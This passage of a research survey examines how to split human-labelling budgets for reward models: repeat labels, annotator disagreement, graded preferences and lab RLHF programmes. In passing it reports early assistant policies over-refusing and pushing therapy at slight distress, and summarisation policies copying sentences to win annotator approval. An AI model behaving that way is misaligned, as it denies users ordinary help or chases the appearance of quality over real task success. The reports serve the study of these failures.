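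Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, compared cheap and accurate labels at equal cost. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to judge answers to commonsense and reading questions. A much smaller model supplied the cheap labels, at an assumed tenth of the price of accurate ones. The Llama model trained on the cheap labels first and then on the accurate ones. The best mix changed with the budget:

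| Budget, in units of one accurate label | Cheap labels in the best mix | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

At a budget of 257, cheap labels made up nine in ten of all labels but only about half the spending. Mallen and Belrose explain that cheap labels improve the model at first, but accurate labels become a better use of money once the model has learned most of what it can from the cheap ones. A model produced the cheap labels and the tasks had right answers, so the thresholds may be different for human preferences.

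Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough comparison between experts and general annotators. Annotators with relevant degrees compared responses to science and engineering prompts. A reward model trained on 4,918 of these comparisons scored 78.4% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench, which test whether a model can identify the better response. A model trained on 18,638 general comparisons scored 77.1% and 69.7%. On these figures, a developer could pay experts up to 3.8 times as much per comparison and get similar accuracy for the same money. But the prompts also differed, so expertise may not explain the result.

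### Several annotators per comparison

Agreement between annotators shows how much a second annotation might add. The agreement figures for these datasets are quadratic-weighted Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The quadratic weighting makes large disagreements count much more than small ones.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures annotator agreement in two datasets. MultiPref has four annotators for each of its 10,000 pairs, and Nvidia's HelpSteer2 has three to five per pair. The HelpSteer2 analysis includes labels that the published dataset leaves out. The *HelpSteer2* paper (2024) reports agreement on helpfulness scores before and after quality control.

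| Dataset | Judgement | Labels included | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Preference | All | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Preference, from the difference in scores | All | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness score | Before quality control | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness score | After quality control | 0.706 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Strength of preference | After quality control | 0.890 |

The higher figures partly result from selection. For both Nvidia datasets, the team collected up to five judgements per item and kept the three that agreed most. If five people chose between A and B by coin toss, at least three would always agree, and keeping those three would produce perfect agreement with no information about the responses. The effect is weaker on a scale with more options, but κ computed after such filtering is still a poor measure of a single new label's reliability. Collecting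 five labels and keeping three also wastes 40% of them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether the way a developer combines labels affects the reward model. They trained one version on the majority choice and another on every annotator's choice. On MultiPref, the majority version matched 66.3% of individual labels and the other matched 64.8%. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 68.3% and 67.8%. With 500 test pairs per dataset, these differences are too small to favour majority voting.

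The majority version was also more confident. On MultiPref pairs where nobody opposed the majority's choice, it gave the response it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning, compared with 67% for the version trained on every choice. This fits the earlier calculation showing that majority votes exaggerate margins.

Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) also found evidence for repeat labels in *Quantity vs Quality*. They divided a fixed budget between new images of handwritten digits and repeat labels on old ones, and added controlled amounts of labelling error. As the errors increased, repeat labels became more valuable relative to new images, because too many wrong labels damaged the classifier. However, each digit has one correct label, which isn't always true of a preference.

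### Error or disagreement

If 70% of labels on a pair favour A, everyone may prefer A but choose the wrong response 30% of the time, or 70% of people may prefer A and the rest prefer B. Labelling more pairs can average out the errors if they are independent. If people disagree, labelling more pairs with one label each only gives a better estimate of the most common preference.

Asking the same people about a pair again would help show whether a 70–30 split comes from random error or stable differences in taste. Two answers from the same person would match 58% of the time if the cause is random error, and always if it is a stable difference in taste. Asking more people doesn't separate these explanations, since both predict the same split. A developer can also look for consistent patterns in each annotator's choices, or ask annotators for their reasons.

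Collecting labels from several annotators per pair shows which pairs are contested. An average of 70% support for the more popular response could mean a 70–30 split on every pair, or unanimity on 40% of pairs and an even split on the rest. Two annotators would agree on 58% of pairs in the first case and 70% in the second. With only one label per pair, the two cases can't be told apart unless contested pairs share features that a model can learn to recognise.

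Zhang, Wang and colleagues found conflicting preferences on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases with only ties or slight preferences. They then examined 50 such pairs from each dataset and assigned one or more causes to each:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
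| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes are differences in what people want, so it is risky to treat every minority vote as a mistake. But identifying the causes also takes judgement, and the researchers agreed only moderately with one another (κ of about 0.6).

The same team designed a reward model that represents disagreement by predicting an average reward and a spread for each response. It learns to match the full set of annotators' choices. If the rewards for responses A and B differ by less than 0.5, the model treats the pair as a tie, and a difference of at least 1.5 means a strong preference. When the average difference is zero and its standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of people will call the pair a tie. When the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that about 23% will strongly prefer A and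 another 23% will strongly prefer B. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would give A a 50% chance of winning in both cases.

The new model predicted preferences about as accurately as ordinary models but was better at finding contested pairs. Given one contested MultiPref pair and one with high agreement, it gave the contested pair the higher disagreement score 61.5% of the time, compared with less than 50% for ordinary models. That is still far from reliable, but a developer could use such a model to decide which pairs to buy more opinions on.

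The number of annotators needed per item depends on what the model should learn. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset with 100 judgements per item. About ten annotators per item provided most of the improvement in predicting the spread of answers, but learning which items people disagree about took 20 to 50. The number of items stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show that ten annotators per item is a better use of a budget than ten times as many items with one annotator each.

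### Graded strength of preference

Annotators can grade how much better one response is than the other without reading anything more. In HelpSteer3-Preference, they mark the preferred response as slightly better, better or much better. Suppose annotators perceive the true margin plus the random noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If they reported exactly what they perceived, each report would provide information of 1/3 about the margin. As calculated earlier, a simple choice provides 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 for a pair on which 90% agree. A grade can therefore provide at most a third more information than a choice for the even pair, and up to 3.7 times as much for the pair with 90% agreement. Three levels in each direction capture only part of this gain.

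Wang and colleagues trained their reward model with a scaled version of the usual loss:

loss = −strength × log P(chosen response preferred)

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) weights each comparison by the strength of the preference, which is 1, 2 or 3, so a comparison where one response is much better counts as much as three where one is slightly better. It reports that in earlier tests, this worked better than ignoring strength or requiring a wider margin for stronger preferences.

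Grades are useful only if annotators use the scale in similar ways. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one labelling company handled the general, science and coding prompts, and its annotators most often rated one response "better" than the other. Another company handled the multilingual prompts, and its judgements clustered around a tie. The team suggests that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. If training was the cause, the scaled loss gives more weight to the first company's comparisons for no good reason.

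Averaging grades can also remove disagreement from the training data. The team dropped items if even the three closest grades were more than two points apart. It also left out pairs whose average grade rounded to zero, including pairs where people slightly preferred different responses. The remaining data suit a reward model meant to predict a shared preference, but the model can't learn from them where people differ.

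### Scores on separate attributes

Annotators can also score each response separately for qualities such as correctness, coherence and length. *HelpSteer* (2023) points out that the work then grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the number of possible pairs grows with its square. With four responses, annotators do four rounds of scoring, but they need six comparisons to judge every pair. Scoring isn't necessarily less work, though, because rating four responses on five attributes takes 20 scores, while ranking them fully takes at most five comparisons.

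Separate scores let a developer change the importance of each quality later without buying new labels, whereas a single preference combines them. For coding prompts in HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators considered comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on these coding preferences scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, which test only correctness, while one trained on science and engineering data scored 66.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference between the annotation guidelines and the test explains the poor result. With separate correctness scores, they could have tested this explanation.

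However, the scores may not improve overall accuracy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that models trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores predicted preferences about as well as Bradley-Terry models trained on choices derived from those scores.

### Written reasons and corrections

In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators give a reason of 10 to 50 words with each choice. Typing alone takes 15 to 75 seconds at 40 words a minute. Dubois and colleagues' annotators needed a little under a minute for a whole comparison, so writing a long reason could more than double the time a simple task takes.

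Annotators' reasons help a developer check whether they follow the guidelines. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 90.1% of the reasons mentioned factors close to the qualities in the guidelines, and only 5.9% mentioned stylistic factors such as politeness. But annotators may leave out influences that they don't notice or that the guidelines discourage. Formatting contributed to about a third of the contested HelpSteer2 pairs that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined.

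It is less clear how much reasons improve training. Wang and colleagues trained reward models to write a critique before giving a score, which raised the best RM-Bench result from 82.4% to 84.2% and the best JudgeBench result from 73.7% to 75.1%. The gain doesn't show what human reasons are worth, because the models wrote the critiques themselves and the team also used a different starting model. These reward models also need more than 100 times as much computation per judgement.

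A correction takes longer to produce but gives a more precise signal. If an annotator fixes one wrong date in an answer, the original and corrected versions form a pair that differs only in that date. Rewriting a whole 300-word answer would take at least seven and a half minutes at 40 words per minute, so corrections make most sense for small mistakes in otherwise good responses.

### Representing different groups

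Collecting more opinions does not help if none of the available responses reflects what some people want. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses reflecting different values, such as religious and secular advice. Preferences varied widely within each country, but 21 language models answering in English almost always gave secular responses that emphasised individual autonomy. These covered only 41% of people's preferences.

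In sets of four ordinary samples from one model, a response with traditional values appeared 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. The team also trained models to favour particular values, with an AI judge as the labeller. After fine-tuning on ordinary samples, models won close to 50% of comparisons with their original versions, even when the samples came from 21 different models. They won about 70 to 90% after fine-tuning on the deliberately varied responses. A developer who wants to represent different groups should therefore vary the responses, which takes computation but no human time, before paying for more annotators.

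The team used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 choices by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Annotators chose among four responses each time and explained 44% of their choices. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour. If a choice took three minutes, ten choices on each of these prompts would cost between $36,000 and $116,000. The same money would pay for one choice on each of 25,820 prompts.

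Ten people are enough to show that a prompt is contested, but not to compare groups on it. With five people from each of two groups, the difference between the groups' support for a response has a standard error of about 32 percentage points. Reducing that to 10 points takes about 50 people per group. A developer can instead combine many prompts that raise the same issue, as long as the groups differ in a similar way on all of them.

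The number of people also matters separately from the number of labels. If annotators have stable tastes, the variance of a group's average is roughly

variance = V_person/number of people + V_other/number of labels

Here V_person is the variance between people's average judgements, and V_other is the remaining variance. With V_person = 0.05 and V_other = 0.20, 1,000 labels from 50 people give a variance of 0.0012, while the same number from 500 people gives 0.0003. Recruiting and training more people costs money, but it may be the best use of the budget if the goal is to represent a group. For a personalised model, several choices from each person are more useful. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 choices.

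### Why evaluation often needs more depth

In training, a reward model can combine weak information from thousands of items. Repeat ratings help more in evaluations that measure how opinion divides, as the simulations in *Forest vs Tree* showed. The table gives the smallest budgets with which Pandita and colleagues could tell their two simulated models apart, using either accuracy, which depends only on the most common rating on each item, or total variation, which compares the full spread:

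| Human ratings of | Accuracy: total ratings (per item) | Total variation: total ratings (per item) | Items with total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) | 8 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) | 6 |
| Offensive texts across cultures | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) | 7 |
| Job-related posts, point of view | 250 (1) | 250 (40) | 6 |
| Job-related posts, job changes | 500 (100) | 250 (240) | 1 |

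The last column is a reason not to copy these plans. A test with eight items can't cover the range of requests people send to a chatbot, and the simulator has no separate topics on which a model might fail. The best division also depended on the statistical test. The figures above come from significance tests, but total variation had its narrowest confidence intervals with only one to eight ratings per item at the same budgets.

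Applying a different quality measure to the same ratings can reverse whether more items or more ratings per item help more. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* found that more ratings per item helped more when the measure was the average size of a model's errors, while more items helped more when it was the share of items on which one model beats another. If one model's error on an item is 0.10 and the other's is 0.12, raising the first to 0.11 changes the average but not the winner. Extra ratings that make the error estimate more precise are therefore less useful when only the winner counts.

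Both studies treated ratings as independent, although annotators bring the same habits to many items. When Pandita and colleagues later tracked raters across items, the budget needed for a significant result rose. For average error on the chatbot safety data, the best number of ratings per item also rose, from 40 to 100.

Extra opinions can also help identify test items that shouldn't have a single winner. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used a reward model trained on annotators' full range of scores to find the 50 most contested prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. On 21 of them, some models complied with the request and others refused, and the judge always preferred the response that complied. A model that correctly followed its developer's cautious refusal policy would therefore get a lower score.

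The cost of collecting many ratings per item is easier to justify if a developer can reuse them. At $1 per rating, ten ratings on each of 1,000 fixed items cost $10,000, or $500 per model if the developer uses them to test 20 models. If people have to judge each new model's responses, the developer pays the $10,000 again for every test.

Research on training still lacks a direct comparison between one label per pair and several labels per pair at the same total number of human labels. MultiPref already contains the labels needed to make it. A researcher could train models on one label for each of its 10,000 pairs and on all four labels for 2,500 pairs, so that both datasets use 10,000 human labels, and then compare the resulting policies. Repeating the test with different random selections of pairs and labels would show how much of any difference came from chance.

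## What labs reported when people did the labelling

AI labs have published accounts of several programmes in which people supplied the labels, covering how much labelling a plan took, how fast the labels arrived and what went wrong. The accounts seldom show what a different division of the same budget would have achieved, because labs rarely pay to run the same programme twice.

### Asking for fewer labels as training goes on

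In an early study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. A reward model learned from these choices while the policy trained against it. Each robot task used 700 comparisons and each game used 5,500.

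The team asked for labels quickly at first and then more slowly. For the games, it started with 500 comparisons of an untrained policy's behaviour. After that, the rate of labelling fell with T, the number of frames of training so far:

labelling rate is proportional to 5,000,000 / (5,000,000 + T)

After 5 million frames the labelling rate is half its starting value, and after 45 million it is a tenth. The team wanted a usable reward model from the start, but it also needed some labels for behaviour the policy would learn later.

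Ziegler and colleagues used a similar plan for language models two years later. Before training began, they fixed the number of labels they wanted to have by each step n:

labels by step n = initial labels + later labels × (1 − (1 − n/total steps)²)

Halfway through training, the squared term is a quarter, so the plan has already used 75% of the later labels. The Atari formula gives almost the same figure for a run of 50 million frames:

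| Training completed | Later labels used, constant rate | Later labels used, Atari games | Later labels used, language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 52% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 89% | 94% |

Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times after the start of training, each time with about the same number of new labels. About half of these retrainings came in the first 29% of training, so they collected labels faster early on. Counted by round, though, the plan resembles the equal schedule that Yang and colleagues later tested, not the decreasing one.

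Neither team reports testing its schedule against a constant rate, so their results show only that a declining rate can work. Contractors on the 2017 project also followed the schedule only loosely. They worked at uneven speeds, and Christiano and colleagues blame one contractor's unusual hours for irregular progress on a robot task.

For the games, they also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, to give new behaviour enough weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, they had dropped the oldest 2,500. Wolf and colleagues' later results suggest that keeping all the labels might have been better, although an Atari policy that starts from random play changes far more than a language model does.

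### People against a perfect labeller

To find informative pairs of clips, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They replaced people with a simulated labeller that always followed the true score to compare this method with choosing pairs at random. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement produced a worse policy than random selection.

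The team called its method a crude approximation, and three models can give only a rough estimate of a prediction's uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues used 100 small networks and got much better results from a related rule. The 2017 result is still an early sign that active selection can do harm, though its labels were simulated.

These tasks have a true score, so the experiment can also compare human labels directly with simulated ones. On the robot tasks, human labels were between 50% and 100% as useful as simulated ones, except for a four-legged robot that learned better from human labels because the instructions told people to favour clips in which it stood upright. On most of the games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often matched 3,300 simulated labels (40% fewer).

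Christiano and colleagues suggest that the gap between human and simulated labels came from mistakes, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, and bursts of labelling that covered only a narrow range of the policy's behaviour. A developer who reads that 3,300 simulated labels are enough might plan for 5,500 human ones, but that ratio comes from single runs with human labellers and could be quite different for long written answers.

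The team also had to decide how long the clips should be. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so shortening them further saved little time. Above a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length, and the team used the shortest clips for which this was true. People similarly need time to read a prompt before they can judge responses to it.

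Labels were cheap enough here that using fewer of them would have saved little money. The team estimated that the five hours of labelling for an Atari run cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

### When fresh labels made a difference

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels, again simulated, at the beginning of training, with poor results. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model was trained only on early play, so it had captured only part of the goal.

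Ziegler and colleagues repeated the test with people and language models. In the online version, annotators judged responses from the current policy throughout training. In the offline version, they judged only responses from the original model. The team then had annotators compare the two finished policies, with a majority of three deciding each item:

| Task | Labels for each policy | Online policy preferred | Offline policy preferred |
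|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story in a happy tone | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Continuing a story with vivid description | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summarising news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts, but its table of results gives 64%.)

Fresh labels made no clear difference on the style tasks. These tasks needed very little data of any kind, and policies trained on 5,000 offline labels were about as good as those trained on 20,000. A language model has already learned much of what happy writing looks like, so a reward model built from it has little left to learn. Summaries are harder to judge, and the offline policy often wrote inaccurate ones.

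The summarisation result is less certain than its size suggests. Each comparison covers 1,024 articles, so chance in the choice of articles could move the figures by only a few points, but chance in training matters much more. On Reddit posts, the policy with 60,000 online labels won only 40% of comparisons against one with 30,000. On news articles, the 60,000-label policy won only 47% against one with 15,000. More labels should not make a policy worse, so differences of 20 points between two training runs may mean little. The team could not afford to repeat runs with human labellers. However, the two summarisation tasks agree about fresh labels, and later experiments with simulated labellers support the same conclusion.

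Bai and colleagues ran a more careful test of fresh data. They trained two policies of 52 billion parameters with the same settings, each using about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. One set came entirely from the original model. The other took about 15,000 comparisons each from the original model, a system that usually picked the best of 16 responses, and policies that the team updated roughly every week. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed set.

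The totals were equal, so extra labels can't explain the improvement. The result supports labelling better and more varied responses, but it does not show that weekly updates are better than monthly ones, or even that reinforcement learning between rounds was necessary. A third of the mixture came from best-of-16 sampling, which needs a reward model but no retraining of the policy. The later comparisons also covered different conversations, and the crowdworkers had probably become better at the job.

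The Anthropic team collected only 22,000 of its 118,000 helpfulness comparisons in the weekly cycle, which ran for about five weeks at roughly 4,400 comparisons a week. Each week the team trained new reward models and policies on old and new data together. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers more alike, so the team had crowdworkers talk to several versions of the policy at the same time.

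### From continuous labelling to batches

After its summarisation experiments, OpenAI stopped labelling continuously. The best policies had learned to copy whole sentences from the original, which they did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news, although their choice of sentences was often sensible. Annotators preferred these extracts to human-written summaries, by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts.

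Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the annotators were judging something different from what the researchers wanted. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and an annotator can check for copying quickly. The agreement figures are consistent with this. When picking the best of four summaries, annotators agreed with one another 46% of the time and with a researcher 38% of the time. Researchers agreed with one another 61% of the time. More labels from the same annotators would have reinforced the copying.

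Because the schedule was continuous, the reward model might already have learned from a careless worker's choices by the time the labelling company identified that worker. Labelling, reward modelling and policy training all ran at the same time, so a bug in any one of them could ruin the whole run. In one case, a bug reversed the sign of the reward overnight, and the policy learned to write sexually explicit text because the instructions told annotators to rate such text very low. The team recommended collecting a batch, training on it with the reward model frozen, and then collecting the next batch from the new policy, a slower cycle that would leave time to check the labels.

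In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) followed this advice on the same kind of Reddit posts. They sent annotators large batches, retrained on all the labels so far, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave annotators regular feedback. On one set of comparisons, annotators now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. People preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones, and this time the model did not copy wholesale.

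The improvement can't be credited to batches alone, because the team also used larger models, changed the training algorithm and supervised its annotators much more closely. The project does show that labels can arrive slowly and still produce a strong policy.

Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in rounds of uneven size. They trained successive reward models on about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 comparisons, so each new round added between about 5,000 and 31,000. They say they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time. Only about 23% of the comparisons included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The rest involved summaries written by people, generated by models trained only by imitation, or selected as the best of several samples.

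### Single labels and imperfect annotators

The same project offers some of the best evidence from human annotators on repeat labels. Stiennon and colleagues found that one annotator agreed with a researcher 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three annotators agreed 77% of the time. They still collected only one label for most comparisons because they wanted as many comparisons as possible.

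The earlier calculation in bits supports them. If the researcher's choice counts as correct, a single label gives 0.14 bits about which summary is better, and the majority of three gives 0.22. Three single labels on three different pairs give 0.43 bits, about twice as much for the same number of labels. Taking the majority also improved accuracy less than it would have if mistakes were independent. Three annotators who are each right 72% of the time would then reach 81%. Annotators may share some mistakes, and the researchers' disagreements also limit how high the measured accuracy can go.

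Discarding doubtful labels did not help either. Annotators in this project rated their confidence on a nine-point scale. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but leaving them out made it worse. Excluding the annotators who agreed least with the others also did not help. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, dropped every comparison that crowdworkers had marked with the weakest level of preference. They don't report how this affected their reward model, but the 2020 result suggests that some of those labels may have been worth keeping.

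The Anthropic team chose to collect varied conversations and many lightly checked judgements, hoping they would give as good a return as a smaller, more thoroughly validated dataset. It selected crowdworkers by spot-checking how well they wrote, on the theory that people who hold interesting conversations also judge answers well. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. The policies still improved a great deal, so low agreement does not make a dataset useless, but nobody collected the smaller, cleaner dataset for comparison.

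*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how OpenAI tested whether its labels for InstructGPT depended on particular people. OpenAI divided its annotators into five groups, trained reward models on labels from four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups that had supplied the training labels. The small drop suggests that more annotators of the same kind would have added little. However, all the annotators had passed the same screening test, so the result doesn't show how well the models would predict the choices of people with very different tastes.

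### More labels or a larger reward model

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 of their comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8%.

At that rate, going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 adds a little over 3% and takes 56,000 more labels, which would cost $56,000 at $1 each. Each further doubling requires as many new labels as have been collected so far. A developer who is still using a small reward model should therefore try training a larger one on the existing labels before ordering more. The larger model needs more compute at every step of policy training, but no more of the annotators' time.

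Working at a much larger scale, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for the chat model in *LLAMA 2*, and the accuracy of their reward models had not levelled off by the end. They argue that, other things being equal, a better reward model leads directly to a better policy. Later work has weakened that argument by finding that accuracy on benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 only weakly predicts the results of PPO. The accuracy curve therefore doesn't show how much the last few hundred thousand comparisons improved the chat model.

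### Six programmes side by side

The programmes differ in size by a factor of more than 200, and they counted different things:

| Programme | Judgements collected | Responses judged together | Form of the judgement | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games, 2017 | 5,500 per game | 2 clips | Choice or tie | Continuous, at a falling rate |
| OpenAI summaries, 2019 | Up to 60,000 per task | 4 | Best of four | Continuous, with the reward model trained 20 times |
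| OpenAI Reddit summaries, 2020 | 64,832 | 2 | Choice with a nine-point confidence scale | Large, irregular batches |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | 4 to 9 | Ranking | Mostly before reinforcement learning, some after |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | About 162,000 | 2 | Choice with a strength | Two large collections, then about five weekly updates |
| Llama 2-Chat, 2023 | 1,418,091 | 2 | Choice with four grades | Weekly batches, five versions of the policy |

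InstructGPT looks small in this table because its dataset is counted in prompts. With four responses each, 33,000 prompts would give 132,000 responses and 198,000 pairs; with nine each, 297,000 responses and almost 1.2 million pairs. The dataset could therefore contain nearly as many pairs as Meta's, but it would cover far fewer requests.

The teams that describe repeat labelling used it rarely. Ziegler and colleagues had 5% of the questions answered by five people each, mainly to measure agreement. In the Anthropic and Llama 2 programmes, the person who wrote each message also chose between the answers, so ordinary comparisons had only one label each.

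The table doesn't show that the larger programmes divided their budgets better, because the later models were larger and better trained before any human feedback, and each team judged success on different tasks.

### Why ranked pairs caused overfitting

The InstructGPT team asked annotators to rank four to nine responses at a time because this produced comparisons faster. When the team split each ranking into pairs, shuffled all the pairs together and trained the reward model on them as if they were independent, the model overfitted during a single pass through the data.

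The reward model overfit because it trained on the same responses repeatedly. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them, so one pass through the shuffled pairs can update the model eight times on the same response. Reward models of this kind tend to overfit when trained on the same data more than once, and shuffling the pairs had much the same effect as extra passes. The model could learn to recognise particular responses instead of learning what made them good.

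*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a simple solution. All the pairs from one prompt go into the same training step, and the loss for that prompt is the average over its pairs:

loss for a prompt = average of −log P(higher-ranked response preferred) over all its pairs

Each response now contributes to one update instead of up to eight. The reward model also processes each response only once, because the same nine scores cover all 36 pairs. Training took less compute, and accuracy on new comparisons improved considerably.

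Averaging also changes how much each prompt counts. Without it, as Lambert points out, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss because they produce more pairs. A prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four. With averaging, both count equally, even though the annotator had to read more than twice as many responses for the first. If the additional responses carry some new information, the ideal weighting is probably somewhere between the two.

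The fix shows how to use rankings without damaging the reward model. It doesn't show that rankings are the best use of annotator time, because the team did not try spending the same time on single pairs from more prompts. The result also suggests why experiments on the number of pairs per prompt can disagree. If a researcher adds pairs and shuffles them, the extra pairs may look useless or harmful when the problem is how the model was trained on them.

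### Two responses and a new prompt each time

Meta made the opposite choice for Llama 2. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses and chose one. Touvron and colleagues say they chose this format mainly because it let them collect the widest range of prompts, and left the alternatives for future work. The two responses came from different versions of the model with different amounts of randomness, which made them less alike.

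Text length helps explain why two responses made sense here. In Meta's data, prompts averaged 31 tokens and responses 234, compared with 336 and 35 in OpenAI's summarisation data. A third response would therefore have added far more reading to a chat comparison than to a summary comparison.

A rough calculation with the earlier cost formula gives a similar answer. A 31-token prompt is about 24 words and takes 35 seconds to type at 40 words a minute. A 234-token response is about 176 words and takes 44 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Writing a prompt therefore takes about 0.8 times as long as reading a response. If scores vary four times as much within prompts as between them, the best number of responses per prompt is √(0.8 × 4), or about 1.8. This ignores the time needed to think of a prompt, which would favour more responses, and the formula strictly applies only to estimating an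 average. Even so, two responses per prompt can be reasonable when annotators have to write every prompt.

Meta's team received labels every week but produced only five successive versions of the policy. The team considered it essential to collect new comparisons from the latest version before each further round of tuning, to keep the reward model up to date. The programme is good evidence that a company can run this cycle with more than a million comparisons. Because Meta followed only one schedule, the programme doesn't show whether half as many versions, or half as many labels per version, would have worked nearly as well.

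Touvron and colleagues also shifted annotators' time from writing example answers for the model to imitate to comparing answers. They examined 180 of the written answers and found that the model's own were often just as good, so they stopped collecting them at 27,540. Writing a good answer takes much longer than choosing between two, so this kind of check can free a large part of a budget.

### Costs outside the label count

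The number of labels in a dataset understates the work behind it. Ziegler and colleagues explain that their labelling company first screened workers with test questions and threw away the answers of those who did badly. In a short project, this screening could easily take more work than producing the labels the team used. A longer project spreads the screening over more labels, which is a reason to keep the same annotators and avoid many small, unrelated purchases.

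The 60,000 labels also included repeated answers to the same questions. If 5% of questions get five answers and the rest get one, the average is 1.2 answers per question, so 60,000 labels cover about 50,000 different questions.

Training annotators also takes time. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips of it. Stiennon and colleagues paid annotators to complete a training course, and had them write down what they understood from each summary before seeing the original post. This slowed every comparison, but it exposed ambiguities that people tend to miss once they know the full story. Collecting their training data took thousands of hours of annotators' time.

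A lab may choose one kind of label over another because it is easier to check. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which can carry more information than a choice between responses. But two good annotators often used the scale differently, and their standards shifted as the policy improved. Many ratings also clustered around values such as 7 and 8, so a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy, while choices between responses were easier to audit.

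Sampling more responses also makes people wait longer. When Bai and colleagues sampled up to 16 responses to pick better ones, crowdworkers told them that the conversations had become slower, and the company raised their pay. Theories that treat extra samples as free omit this delay. Generating all the responses in advance avoids it, but that isn't possible in a live conversation, where each reply depends on what the person has just written.

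How a lab pays people also affects the work. The Anthropic team found it easier to encourage careful conversations on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour, but workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of the total. Roughly 20 people produced most of the dataset. Touvron and colleagues noticed that model quality varied widely depending on which company had supplied the written answers. A developer who changes supplier halfway through a project may therefore attribute a change in model quality to more labels or newer responses when the new supplier caused it.

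Some labels can be used for both training and monitoring. Ziegler and colleagues tracked the policy's progress by having annotators compare its responses with the original model's, and also trained the reward model on those comparisons. The Anthropic team did the same with comparisons between versions of its assistant. Stiennon and colleagues included a standard set of matchups in most batches, between human-written summaries and those of an early model. They watched for changes in how often people preferred each, which would have shown that the annotators' standards were drifting. Because the labels were also useful for training, this monitoring required very little extra labelling.

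A large set of labels can still contain few examples of the behaviour a developer wants. For about 42,000 of its first 86,000 comparisons, Anthropic had people try to provoke harmful answers and choose the more harmful of the two. Each conversation therefore moved towards worse behaviour, and the data contained few thoughtful replies to dangerous requests. Early policies learned to overreact to anything sensitive, such as by telling users to seek therapy at the slightest sign of distress. Bai and colleagues partly corrected this by using a larger share of ordinary requests in reinforcement learning. For future work, they planned to have people choose the best available response to a harmful request, which would take no more labels than choosing the worst.

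## How the best division changes as models improve

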